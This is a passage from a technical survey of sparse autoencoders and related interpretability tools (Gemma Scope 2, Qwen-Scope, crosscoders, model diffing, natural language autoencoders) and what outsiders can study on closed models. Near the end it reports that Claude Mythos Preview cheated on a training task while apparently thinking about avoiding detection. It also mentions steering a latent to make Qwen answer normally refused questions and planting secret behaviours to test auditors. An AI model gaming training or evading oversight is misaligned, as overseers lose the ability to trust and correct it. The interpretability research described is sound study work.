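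### The contents of Gemma Scope 2

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, extended the approach to all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each size has a base model, trained to predict text, and a chat model, trained further to answer users. The suite covers both:

| Type | Layers | Latents | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs at the same three sites | Every layer | 16K, 262K | 10, 100 |
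| SAEs at the same three sites | Four layers | 16K, 65K, 262K, and 1M for the residual stream | 10, 50, 150 |
| Transcoders, with and without skip connections | Every layer | 16K, 262K | 10, 100 |
| Transcoders, with and without skip connections | Four layers | 16K, 65K, 262K | 10, 50, 150 |
| Crosscoders | Four layers together | 65K, 262K, 524K, 1M | 50, 150 |
| CLTs, for the 270M and 1B models | All layers together | 262K, 524K | 50, 150 |

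The widths are powers of two, so 262K means 262,144, which appears as 256k in some of the documentation. The four layers are about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. In the 27B model they are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53, counting from zero.

The five model sizes have 188 layers in total. With three sites, two widths, two sparsity levels and two versions of each model, the first row of the table alone accounts for 4,512 SAEs. For the four selected layers, McDougall and colleagues also trained one combination of width and sparsity with several random seeds, which lets researchers check whether an interesting latent reappears with a different seed.

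The team trained the base models' SAEs on text like Gemma 3's own pretraining data, which Google hasn't published, so outsiders can't repeat the training exactly. For the chat models, the team took user prompts from two public datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had each Gemma model write the answers. It then trained the base model's SAEs further on these conversations.

The first suite's training loss added a fixed penalty for each active latent. This suite's loss instead penalizes the squared distance between L0 and a target, which makes it easier to get the intended sparsity. It also includes a second penalty to discourage latents from being active too often.

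The team also used Matryoshka training, in which the first few thousand latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. This is meant to reduce feature absorption, where a general latent fails to activate in some cases because a more specific latent activates instead. For instance, a latent for words that begin with S might not activate on "snake" because there is a separate latent for snakes, so anyone relying on the general latent would miss that word.

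Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over 1 trillion parameters. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team that built the suite says it has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority but still hopes others will find the suite useful.

### Reconstruction and interpretability results

Both Gemma Scope papers use two measures of how well x̂ replaces x. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the SAE's average squared error by the error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 means perfect reconstruction and 1 is no better than guessing the average. Delta loss is the increase in the language model's loss when x̂ replaces x while the model runs.

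In Gemma Scope 2, as in the first suite, delta loss was highest for SAEs on the residual stream, although FVU was similar at all three sites. Delta loss is probably highest there because all the information later layers receive from earlier ones passes through the stream, while a single MLP or attention layer adds only a small part of it.

The papers show these results mostly as graphs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides some independent figures for the first suite, measured on Wikipedia text at layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B:

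| Latents | Measured L0 | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| 16K | 38 | 0.226 |
| 16K | 76 | 0.186 |
| 65K | 118 | 0.121 |

Doubling the number of active latents in the narrow SAE only reduced the unexplained variance from about 23% to 19%. The wider SAE did better, but it also used more latents at once, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from its width.

McDougall and colleagues also tested whether the latents are easy to interpret. They gave a language model texts on which a latent was active and texts on which it wasn't, and asked the model to write an explanation of the latent. The model then used this explanation to predict which of a new set of texts would activate the latent. Latents that were active more often scored slightly lower. The extra penalty worked as intended, since no latent in the SAEs they examined was active on more than 10% of tokens, while the first suite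 had a cluster of latents that were active very often.

Skip connections improved the reconstructions of both transcoders and CLTs. CLTs also needed fewer latents than single-layer transcoders to account for a given share of a prediction, though the paper illustrates this with only one prompt, on the chat version of Gemma 3 1B.

These tests provide little evidence about whether a latent matches a concept the model uses. McDougall and colleagues note that researchers still don't agree on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

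### Suites for Llama, Qwen, gpt-oss and Gemma 4

Other groups have released suites for several more families, though most cover fewer sites. Alibaba's Qwen team published its own in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). The suite includes two mixture-of-experts models, for which the team trained some wider SAEs. For *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another group at Alibaba trained a suite for the chat versions of Qwen3 and compared it with earlier ones, including Llama Scope. The group promised in June to release the weights "in the coming months".

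According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, its newest suite covers the Gemma 3 family. David Chanin and Decode Research have released SAEs for Gemma 4, which Neuronpedia dates to May 2026 on its *gemma-4-e4b* page and to June on its *Gemma-4-E2B* page. Neuronpedia's *GPT-OSS-20B* page lists SAEs by the researcher Andy Arditi for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

| Suite | Date | Models and layers | Sites | Latents |
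|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B, every layer | Residual stream, attention, MLP, and transcoders | 32K, 128K |
| Arditi's gpt-oss SAEs | September 2025 | gpt-oss-20b, including layers 11 and 15 | Residual stream | 131K |
| Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, every layer | Residual stream | 32K to 128K |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | June 2026 (paper) | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, every layer, and the first nine layers of 8B | Residual stream, attention and MLP, but only the residual stream in 8B | 16K, 65K |
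| Chanin's Gemma 4 SAEs | May or June 2026 | Gemma 4 E2B, E4B and 31B, selected layers | Residual stream | 65K, 131K |

Two suites can use the same name for different sites. Gemma Scope's attention SAEs read the heads' outputs before W_O, whereas those of He and colleagues read the result after it. Gemma Scope's SAEs can show which heads a latent draws on, because each head still has its own entries in the vector before W_O.

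This difference may help explain why replacing the attention output with its reconstruction did more harm than replacing the residual stream in He and colleagues' Qwen3 models, while the Gemma teams found the opposite. The models, the training data and the method of choosing latents also differed, so the cause is unclear.

SAE training also excludes some activations. Gemma Scope excludes those at the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. *Qwen-Scope* filters out activations with extreme norms, which mostly occur at the first token in Qwen3 1.7B and 8B. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested a Qwen-Scope SAE at layer 7 of Qwen3 8B without removing any activations and found an FVU of 1.02, slightly worse than always predicting the average activation. A few extreme activations can dominate this measure, so users should apply the same filter before judging or using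 the SAE.

### Loading an SAE and changing its latents

Most researchers load released SAEs with the SAELens library. Its original wrapper relied on HookedTransformer, which doesn't support Gemma 3, so it now has a second one built on TransformerBridge. This example is adapted from SAELens' *Usage Guide*:

```python
model = SAETransformerBridge.boot_transformers("google/gemma-3-4b-it")

sae = SAE.from_pretrained(
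    sae_id="layer_17_width_16k_l0_medium",
    release="gemma-scope-2-4b-it-res")

logits, cache = model.run_with_cache_with_saes(text, saes=[sae])
```

The `release` names the model and the site, and the `sae_id` gives the layer, width and sparsity. Each SAE comes with a record of its model and hook point, which the wrapper uses to attach it in the right place. Once the SAE is attached, the cache includes the latents' strengths along with the usual activations. The record can also contain the corresponding Hugging Face name, for people who collect activations with nnsight or ordinary PyTorch hooks.

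Google's *Gemma Scope 2* model card recommends 65K or 262K latents and medium sparsity (an L0 of 30 to 60) for most purposes. The card's sample code for the 4B model tries to load layer 12 from a folder that contains only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. Layer 12 is in the folder that covers every layer, which offers fewer widths and sparsity levels.

To change a latent, a researcher edits f to get a new list f′ and decodes it. The decoded result also contains the SAE's reconstruction error, which would affect the model even if f′ were the same as f. SAELens can add the error back:

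x′ = x̂(f′) + (x − x̂(f)) = x + W_dec · (f′ − f)

In the earlier example with one active latent, x was (4, 3) and x̂ was (2.88, 3.84), so the error was (1.12, −0.84). Setting the latent to zero leaves only that error, which is the part of the activation the SAE didn't capture.

The option is off by default. The guide's nnsight example for removing latents doesn't add the error back, so any change in the output comes from both the removed latents and the imperfect reconstruction. Running the same code without removing any latents would show how much the reconstruction contributes.

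### Looking up latents on Neuronpedia

An SAE file contains only numbers, so a researcher who finds an active latent still has to find out what it responds to. Neuronpedia has a page for each latent in many of the released suites. For example, its page for latent 2026 in one of the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B gives the explanation "sequences of tabs", written by GPT-4o mini. The page also links to similar latents and gives the location of the SAE's weights on Hugging Face.

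Each SAE has its own identifier, which consists of the model, the layer, a short description and the author, according to Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder*. For example, `GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB` is Joseph Bloom's residual stream SAE for layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. Two researchers can therefore use the identifier and a latent number to refer to the same direction, whereas latent numbers from SAEs they had each trained themselves would not correspond.

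The explanations are less stable. In November 2025, Neuronpedia announced in *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* that it had replaced many Gemma Scope labels with ones from a newer method. A paper that relies on a label should therefore quote it, preferably with some of the texts it is based on. Those texts come from a limited sample. The page for latent 2026 draws on 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each, about 4.7 million tokens in total, so a latent active once in a million tokens would have only about five examples.

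The site can also run some models on a user's own text, show which latents the text activates, and steer the models with those latents. This works even for Llama 3.3 70B, with an SAE that Goodfire trained for layer 50. Other SAEs, such as the one for the 31B model in Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs*, have only the stored pages.

Neuronpedia also draws attribution graphs, which show the latents that led to a prediction and the connections between them. For Gemma 2 2B, users can build the graph from either Gemma Scope's transcoders or a separately trained cross-layer transcoder, and see whether the explanation depends on that choice. Users can do all of this in a browser, without the model's weights or a GPU.

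### The size of one SAE and the cost of a suite

Gemma 3 27B's residual stream has 5,376 numbers per token. An SAE with 262,144 latents needs an encoder and a decoder matrix of that size:

2 × 262,144 × 5,376 ≈ 2.82 billion weights

The biases and thresholds add only about half a million parameters. In 32-bit precision, the SAE takes up 11.3 gigabytes. One such SAE for each of the 62 layers comes to 175 billion weights, more than six times as many as the model has.

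This also limits how researchers can use the suite. A set of transcoders this wide for every layer would take about 350 gigabytes even in 16-bit precision, compared with 22 gigabytes for transcoders with 16,384 latents each. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests using the narrower ones to trace circuits, especially in the larger models.

Training SAEs costs far more than storing their finished weights. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on 8 billion tokens. For that many tokens, the 27B model's activations from one residual stream layer take up 172 terabytes in 32-bit precision, over 15,000 times as much as the SAE trained on them. The team could have recomputed the activations for each SAE, but it estimated that storing them for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than computing them again.

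Training is also slow. For an SAE with 131,072 latents, Lieberum and colleagues needed 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, so eight billion tokens take about a day. If that figure was for Gemma 2 9B, an SAE with 262,144 latents for Gemma 3 27B would take about three days, because the SAE has three times as many weights. Gemma Scope 2 has 124 SAEs of this size for the residual stream of the base model alone, two for each layer, and training them one after another on those eight chips would take just over a year. The first Gemma Scope as a whole took more than 20% as much computation as training GPT-3.

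Few groups outside the large AI companies can afford this, but a smaller suite is feasible. He et al. used 14 GPUs for theirs. *gemma-loupe* covers all 35 layers of Gemma 4 E2B with 49,152 latents each, or about 5 billion weights in total. Kruger, in *60 Layers of Interpretability*, released SAEs for all 60 layers of Gemma 4 31B, with 43,008 latents per layer. These suites offer fewer widths and sparsity levels. Kruger also published explanations for only 50 latents per layer, so anyone who finds that another latent matters in an experiment has to work out what it responds to.

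## Whether trained dictionaries carry over to another model

Like a probe, an SAE works only on the model, layer and site it was trained on. An SAE for Gemma 3 27B won't run on the 4B model, whose residual stream is narrower. An SAE for Llama 3.1 8B would run on Qwen3 8B without an error, since both residual streams have 4,096 dimensions, but its latents would be meaningless.

Each new family therefore needs its own suite of dictionaries. How much of the old work carries over depends on how much the two models differ.

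### From a base model to its chat version

The easiest case is transfer between a base model and its chat version, which starts from the base model's weights. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE on the base version and one on the chat version of each of three models, both at a middle layer of the residual stream. They then applied each SAE to the other version's activations, replaced those activations with the SAE's reconstructions, and measured how well the model still predicted ordinary text.

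On the chat version of Mistral 7B, the SAE trained on the base model did almost as well as the one trained on the chat model, though it used more latents per token. Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave similar results. The SAEs for the first Gemma 2B didn't transfer, and the weights of its base and chat versions were unusually far apart.

The results exclude tokens with extreme activations, which make up under 1% of the total. Most are start-of-text markers or line breaks, and the swapped SAEs reconstructed them very badly. The measure is also lenient. Setting the activation to zero raises the loss of Mistral's chat version from 1.70 to 10.37, so an SAE that raised it to 1.90 would count as recovering 97.7% of the difference. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that setting the activation to zero is an unrealistic baseline.

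Training the base SAE a little further solved the problem of extreme activations. After 5 million tokens from the chat model, it matched an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million and used fewer latents. The researchers didn't check whether the fine-tuned SAE's latents were as easy to interpret.

Gemma Scope 2's chat SAEs started from the base SAEs in the same way. According to McDougall and colleagues, this speeds up training and lets researchers compare the chat and base SAEs directly.

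Two measurements on Gemma 2 2B help show when the extra training is worthwhile. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) used one of the base model's SAEs on both the base and chat models. The SAE's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.863 on the base model and 0.886 on the chat model. The SAE transferred well, since the two increases were similar, but both were large.

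*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also found similar losses for base and chat SAEs, but it separately tested how well each reconstructed the direction that makes the model refuse harmful requests. The reconstruction's cosine similarity with the original direction was 0.98 for the chat SAE (an angle of about 11 degrees) and 0.86 for the base SAE (about 31 degrees). Models learn most of their refusal behaviour in chat training, so a base SAE is likely to be weakest on directions like this one, and the average loss on ordinary text hardly reflects that weakness.

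### Further training and pruning

Researchers also reuse SAEs on models they have fine-tuned themselves. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* concludes that whether this works depends on the model and the fine-tuning process. It can also depend on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied a diffusion language model, which generates text by refining many tokens together, and found that SAEs trained on the base model worked on the instruction-tuned version at every tested layer except the deepest.

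Reinforcement learning seems to change the latents little. *SAEPO* (2026) applied one fixed SAE to Qwen3 1.7B before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Of the 1,000 latents most often active before training, 94.3–97.1% were still in the top 1,000 afterward. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) trained one SAE per layer on the base model and all its later checkpoints together. The changes were small and mostly affected a few late-layer latents that handle answer format. Steering the base model with these latents recovered most of the gain in accuracy.

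*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) is less reassuring about training on example answers. It found that the activations as a whole barely changed, but the latents of a fixed SAE changed substantially. The results of the two studies are compatible, because they measured different things and different kinds of training may have different effects. A latent can remain among the 1,000 most active and still respond to different tokens than before. Anyone who reuses an SAE to make a claim about one latent should therefore recheck the texts that activate it.

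An SAE can still fit a model fairly well after pruning, which sets some of the model's weights to zero to save computation. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) removed half the weights of Gemma 3 1B and applied an official Gemma Scope 2 SAE. Pruning with a method called Wanda raised the unexplained variance from 0.011 to 0.024. Simply removing the smallest weights raised it to 0.077 and reduced the average number of active latents from 11.4 to 4.5.

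### Checkpoints and model sizes

Tests on successive versions of a model have mostly used checkpoints from a single training run. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trained crosscoders across checkpoints, instead of layers, using Pythia, a family of open research models. Replacing the models' activations with the crosscoders' reconstructions usually raised the loss by less than 0.2. For checkpoints further apart in training, the increase was about 0.35 and more latents were never active.

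The directions probably change most early in training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fitted a dictionary to the final unembedding matrix of Pythia 160M and found that it failed on early checkpoints. That dictionary describes weights, not activations, so the result is only indirect evidence about SAEs. Transferring a dictionary between separate releases, such as Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, is harder than between two checkpoints of one model, because the later release doesn't continue the earlier one's training.

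Two sizes of one model also have separate weights, but they usually share a tokenizer and similar training data. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned maps between the residual streams of a small model A and a larger model B:

h_B ≈ P_up · h_A + b_up

h_A ≈ P_down · h_B + b_down

They fitted the matrices and biases by running both models on the same text and minimizing the squared error. To use A's SAE on B, one maps B's activation down, applies the SAE and maps the reconstruction back up. All the maps are linear apart from the biases, so they can be merged into the SAE's own weights:

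W_enc′ = W_enc · P_down  and  b_enc′ = W_enc · b_down + b_enc

W_dec′ = P_up · W_dec  and  b_dec′ = P_up · b_dec + b_up

Moving an SAE to a larger model produces an ordinary SAE for that model, but a fairly poor one. Moving one from Gemma 2 2B to 9B left up to 42% of the variance unexplained. One reason is that the 2B model's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions and the 9B model's has 3,584, so the moved SAE can't detect anything in at least 1,280 of them.

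A transferred dictionary works better as a starting point for training. Starting from one in Pythia, Chen and colleagues needed 30–50% less computation to reach a high explained variance than with random weights, even counting the computation used to learn the maps. Latents for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while those for particular subjects tended to transfer either well or badly.

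### Matching latents between families

Since latent numbers don't correspond between separately trained SAEs, researchers need a rule for deciding which latents match. *Towards Universality* (2024) compared Pythia with Mamba by running both on the same million tokens. For each latent i in Pythia, it looked for the Mamba latent j whose strengths rose and fell most similarly:

ρ_i = max_j corr(f_i, g_j)

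Here f_i and g_j are the two latents' strengths over all the tokens. If a Pythia latent has strengths (0, 2, 0, 4) on four tokens and a Mamba latent has (0, 1, 0, 2), their correlation is 1, even though the Pythia latent is twice as strong. The matches aren't always mutual, since the Mamba latent may correlate better with a different Pythia latent.

This method needs both models to split the text in the same places. When the tokenizers differ, newer studies group each model's tokens into spans that cover the same text. If one model splits a word into three tokens and another into two, the researcher compares the activations at the word's last token in each model.

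Another option is a learned map like that of Chen and colleagues, which also lets researchers compare directions. A third option is to train a crosscoder on both models, so that the latents correspond from the start.

Comparing the directions of two latents and comparing when they activate can give different answers about whether they match. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) proves that two latents can have identical directions but never be active together, or have perpendicular directions but always be active together. A third possible test is whether removing each latent has the same effect on the model's output.

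One-to-one matching also fails when one SAE splits a concept into more latents than the other. Suppose one SAE has a single latent for days of the week and another has seven, one for each day, which activate as strongly as the general latent and account for equal shares of its activity. By the measure of Suvorikova and colleagues, the general latent's similarity to each of the seven is √(1/7), or about 0.38. Someone looking for one close match would conclude that the second SAE lacks the concept. Their method instead spreads each latent's activity over several counterparts, so it can assign a seventh of the general latent's activity to each day's latent.

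### Two SAEs for the same model

Before interpreting a mismatch between two models, researchers need to know how well two SAEs for the same model agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, using identical data and changing only the random starting weights. The SAEs shared 30% of their latents. TopK SAEs depended more on the starting weights than an older type did, even at the same sparsity.

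If a study matches 30% of the latents in Llama to latents in Qwen, the unmatched 70% may not reflect differences between the models, because two dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds can also learn different latents. The study should report the match between two such dictionaries alongside the match between families.

The disagreement is less serious than the 30% suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an independently trained SAE, and found that stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

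Unstable latents can still reflect real structure. Suppose a model uses a plane to represent some property. One SAE might describe that plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both pairs span the same plane, but no direction in one pair has a cosine above 0.71 with either direction in the other. A matching rule that required a cosine of 0.8 would find no shared latents. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data, where they knew the true structure. Comparing groups of latents is therefore safer than comparing them one at a time.

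### One dictionary for several families

The strongest evidence for shared features comes from training on several models at once. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) used versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 with one to two billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share a list of 32,768 latents.

For each piece of text, the encoders produce four lists of latent strengths, one per model. The method scales the lists to equal norm, so that the model with the largest activations doesn't dominate, and adds them up. The 128 latents with the highest totals are active for all four models. In half of the training steps, the method selects latents using only one randomly chosen model's list, so that the finished SAE can be used with a single model. The method also trains one model's latents to reconstruct the other models' activations.

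The table compares the result with four separate SAEs, whose latents Ognev and colleagues matched afterwards by correlation:

| Measure | Separate SAEs | SharedSAE, one model selecting |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, on average | 0.831 | 0.803 |
| Loss recovered, compared with an average activation | 0.963 | 0.957 |
| Change in predicted probabilities (KL divergence) | 0.274 | 0.330 |
| Overlap between two models in a latent's 50 strongest tokens | 15 | 37 |

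Sharing the latents reduces accuracy only slightly, and the same latent usually responds to the same text in different models. Researchers can also add models later without changing the dictionary. Ognev and colleagues kept the latents fixed and trained only a new encoder and decoder for the hybrid model Qwen3.5 2B. With these, the shared latents explained 97% as much variance as an SAE made for that model alone. In similar tests, adding a model took under 50 minutes on one GPU.

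Part of the agreement comes from the training method. In an earlier, smaller run, removing the requirement to reconstruct the other models reduced the overlap among all four models from 20 to 10 of the 50 strongest tokens. When latents were selected separately for each model, only 59 of the 128 latents per token were common to all four, although those 59 accounted for most of the reconstruction.

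The latents also affect the models differently, and scores for a latent's effect on the output had a correlation of only 0.48 between models. A description of what activates a latent may therefore carry over, but its effect has to be tested again. The study used small models, English text and mainly one depth, so it doesn't show that a dictionary for Llama 3.1 405B could be shared with DeepSeek.

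Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, map each model's activations into a shared 3,072-dimensional space, then train one SAE there. For the same text, two models shared about 24 of their 32 active latents. This also held for OLMo 2 7B, which they added after fixing the shared space.

However, Kim and colleagues had selected the models for compatibility. They fitted a linear map from each candidate to Llama 3.2 3B and tested whether it could pick out the matching text from 4,096 options. The map succeeded at least 90% of the time for the models they kept and at most 5% of the time for those they rejected. Their results are good evidence that some families share a great deal, but the rejected models are evidence against assuming that every pair does.

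### Crosscoders that look for differences

A shared dictionary can also show how two models differ. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used crosscoders to study what chat training changes. A crosscoder gives latent i one direction in each model, d_i^A and d_i^B. The usual measure of whether the latent belongs to model A is

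R_i = ‖d_i^A‖ / (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

A value near 1 means that only model A uses the latent, and 0.5 means that both models use it equally. But training rewards latents that help reconstruct both models, so it tends to miss those specific to one.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved 5% of the crosscoder's latents for each model and blocked them from reconstructing the other. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B on 100 million pairs of activations. As a check, they took a direction, found without the crosscoder, that makes Llama flatter users and translated it through the shared latents. The translated direction had a similar effect on Qwen.

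One of Qwen's own latents was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it produced propaganda, and weakening it made the model answer questions about Tiananmen Square that it normally refused. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent in gpt-oss-20b that controlled refusals over copyright, which they hadn't known to look for.

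Most latents in the reserved groups didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Results also varied with the random seed. All three runs found the Communist Party latent, but only two found the one for American exceptionalism. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method to find candidates, which researchers then have to test. They also point out that a latent exclusive to Qwen doesn't mean Llama lacks the concept, since Llama may represent it in a way that no single direction captures.

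### The dispute over the usefulness of SAEs

Even within one model, SAEs have done worse than simpler methods on some practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared classifiers built on SAE latents with ordinary probes on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage for the SAEs. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests, linear probes generalized better than SAE latents to kinds of prompts not seen in training. The team cited such results in March 2025 when it lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research.

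The team still released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. McDougall and colleagues write that they are less excited about designing new kinds of SAE but interested in using existing ones to trace circuits and debug strange behaviour. One open problem they list is finding tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines. Releasing the suite is consistent with the team's doubts, since other researchers can test its uses without having to train SAEs themselves.

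The main reply to the negative results is that they test SAEs for the wrong use. A probe can find only what someone has labelled, while an SAE can reveal something nobody thought to look for. Kenny Peng and colleagues make this argument in their 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. The copyright latent in gpt-oss-20b is an example, but there are many uninteresting latents around it, so such discoveries require a lot of checking.

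Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's latents as a useful way to break down activations, but not as a complete list of the features a model uses. On this view, training a new SAE for each model is acceptable as long as it helps with the task at hand, but it is a bigger problem for studies that try to count the features two models share.

### What a probe needs on a new model

A probe for a known concept is much easier to move to another model. The researcher can reuse the same labelled texts and only has to run them through the new model, choose a layer and refit the classifier. On a stream of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has 4,097 parameters, while an SAE with 131,072 latents has about 1.07 billion.

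Kim and colleagues fitted probes for nine properties, including toxicity and sentiment, using 200 labelled texts per property. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes fitted separately to each of four models averaged 0.963.

They also trained one set of probes in their common space and applied it unchanged to OLMo. The probes averaged 0.959 without any labelled OLMo examples. The weakest result was for social bias, at 0.853, compared with at least 0.956 on the four models used in training. About 10,000 matched positions of unlabelled text were enough to connect OLMo to the space.

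Refitting a few probes on the same 200 texts is simpler than building this connection, and it also works for models that failed the compatibility test. The connection is more useful for an SAE, because training a new one takes far more data and computation.

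## What closed weights prevent, and what outsiders can still do

Outsiders can supply the labelled texts for a probe on Claude, GPT or Gemini, but they can't get the activations needed to fit it. Shared hook names and adapters don't help, because they only work with access to the model's internals.

### Five levels of access

Developers can offer more than text without releasing the weights. Some also report how likely the model thought each token was, or let customers train a private version. The table shows which analyses each level of access permits:

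| Access | Logit lens | Probes | Activation patching | SAEs | What else it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | No | No | No | No | Comparing answers to different prompts |
| Output probabilities | Only at the last layer, where it equals the ordinary output | No | No | No | Measuring how strongly the model prefers one word to another |
| Fine-tuning through an API | No | No | No | No | Training a version with a known hidden behaviour |
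| Remote reading of activations | Yes, if the server also applies the final normalization and unembedding | Yes | Only if users can write activations too | Training them and reading latents, but not steering | Comparing activations across prompts |
| Full weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gradients, pruning and any new method |

Output probabilities are more useful than they look. The softmax divides every token's score by the same total, so the total cancels when a researcher compares two tokens:

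log p_a − log p_b = z_a − z_b

The right-hand side is the logit difference from Nanda's patching example with John and Mary. An API that returned both names' probabilities would give the same measurement. Those probabilities would not show which layers carried the information to the last token, because finding that out meant copying activations from one run into another.

A fine-tuning API lets customers change a model's weights without seeing them. They upload example conversations, and the developer trains a private copy of the model and runs it for them. A researcher could use this to plant a secret behaviour in a closed model and test whether an auditor can uncover it through conversation, but could not use it to find where in the model the behaviour is stored.

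Researchers only need to be able to read a model's activations to train an SAE on them. To test whether a latent affects the output, they must also be able to change the activations. NDIF allows both on the open models it hosts.

### Circuit graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku

Developers have full access to their own models, and Anthropic publishes much of what it finds. Its paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) uses attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to particular prompts. One prompt was the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit", and the analysis showed that the model already represented this word at the end of the first line.

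Anyone can open the graphs in a browser, follow the connections and judge whether the labels seem reasonable. A researcher would need Haiku's weights and activations, and the dictionary that Anthropic trained on them, to reproduce a graph. A researcher with only text access could ask for the couplet a hundred times and count how often it ends in "rabbit". The count wouldn't settle whether the model plans ahead, because a model that chose its rhyme at the last moment might write "rabbit" just as often.

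Outsiders can still repeat the method on open models such as Gemma 2 2B, using circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia to draw the same kind of graph. Finding planning in one of these models would show that the method can detect it outside Haiku, but it wouldn't confirm the graph for Haiku.

### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic later used a different method to look for the same planning in Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained Claude models to describe activations in ordinary sentences.

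A natural language autoencoder (NLA) starts with two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer V, receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of it. The second copy, the reconstructor R, contains only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimizes the average squared error:

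L = E ‖h_l − R(V(h_l))‖²

This formula doesn't force the descriptions to be readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. After this stage, the reconstructions explained roughly 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and the finished NLAs reached 60–80%.

In the rabbit couplet, the NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, changed related words, and ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They then steered Opus 4.6 with the difference between the two outputs. The steering worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". Anthropic had now found planning in two of its models by two methods, which is better evidence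 than either result alone, but no outsider could check either one.

Anthropic also used NLAs to audit Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers followed this up and found faulty training data, with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* also reports that when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions indicated that it was thinking about how to avoid detection.

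The descriptions can contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, an NLA's description might include a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several neighbouring tokens. Outsiders can measure the error rate on an open model because they can choose the texts and read every description, whereas for Claude they see the excerpts that Anthropic selected.

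Anthropic released its training code and several trained NLAs. According to a forum discussion, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, these NLAs are for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. Another researcher, Chalnev, independently developed a closely related method at about the same time. Outsiders can therefore test the method, but not the findings on Claude. Even if they could read Claude's activations remotely, they couldn't repeat those findings with the published method, because both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model being studied.

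### The Jacobian lens on Claude and on open models

The Jacobian lens is much easier to move between models. Anthropic introduced it in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, as a refinement of the logit lens. The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. The Jacobian lens first translates the activation with a matrix J_l:

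J_l = E [∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t]

logits = W_U · norm(J_l · h_l)

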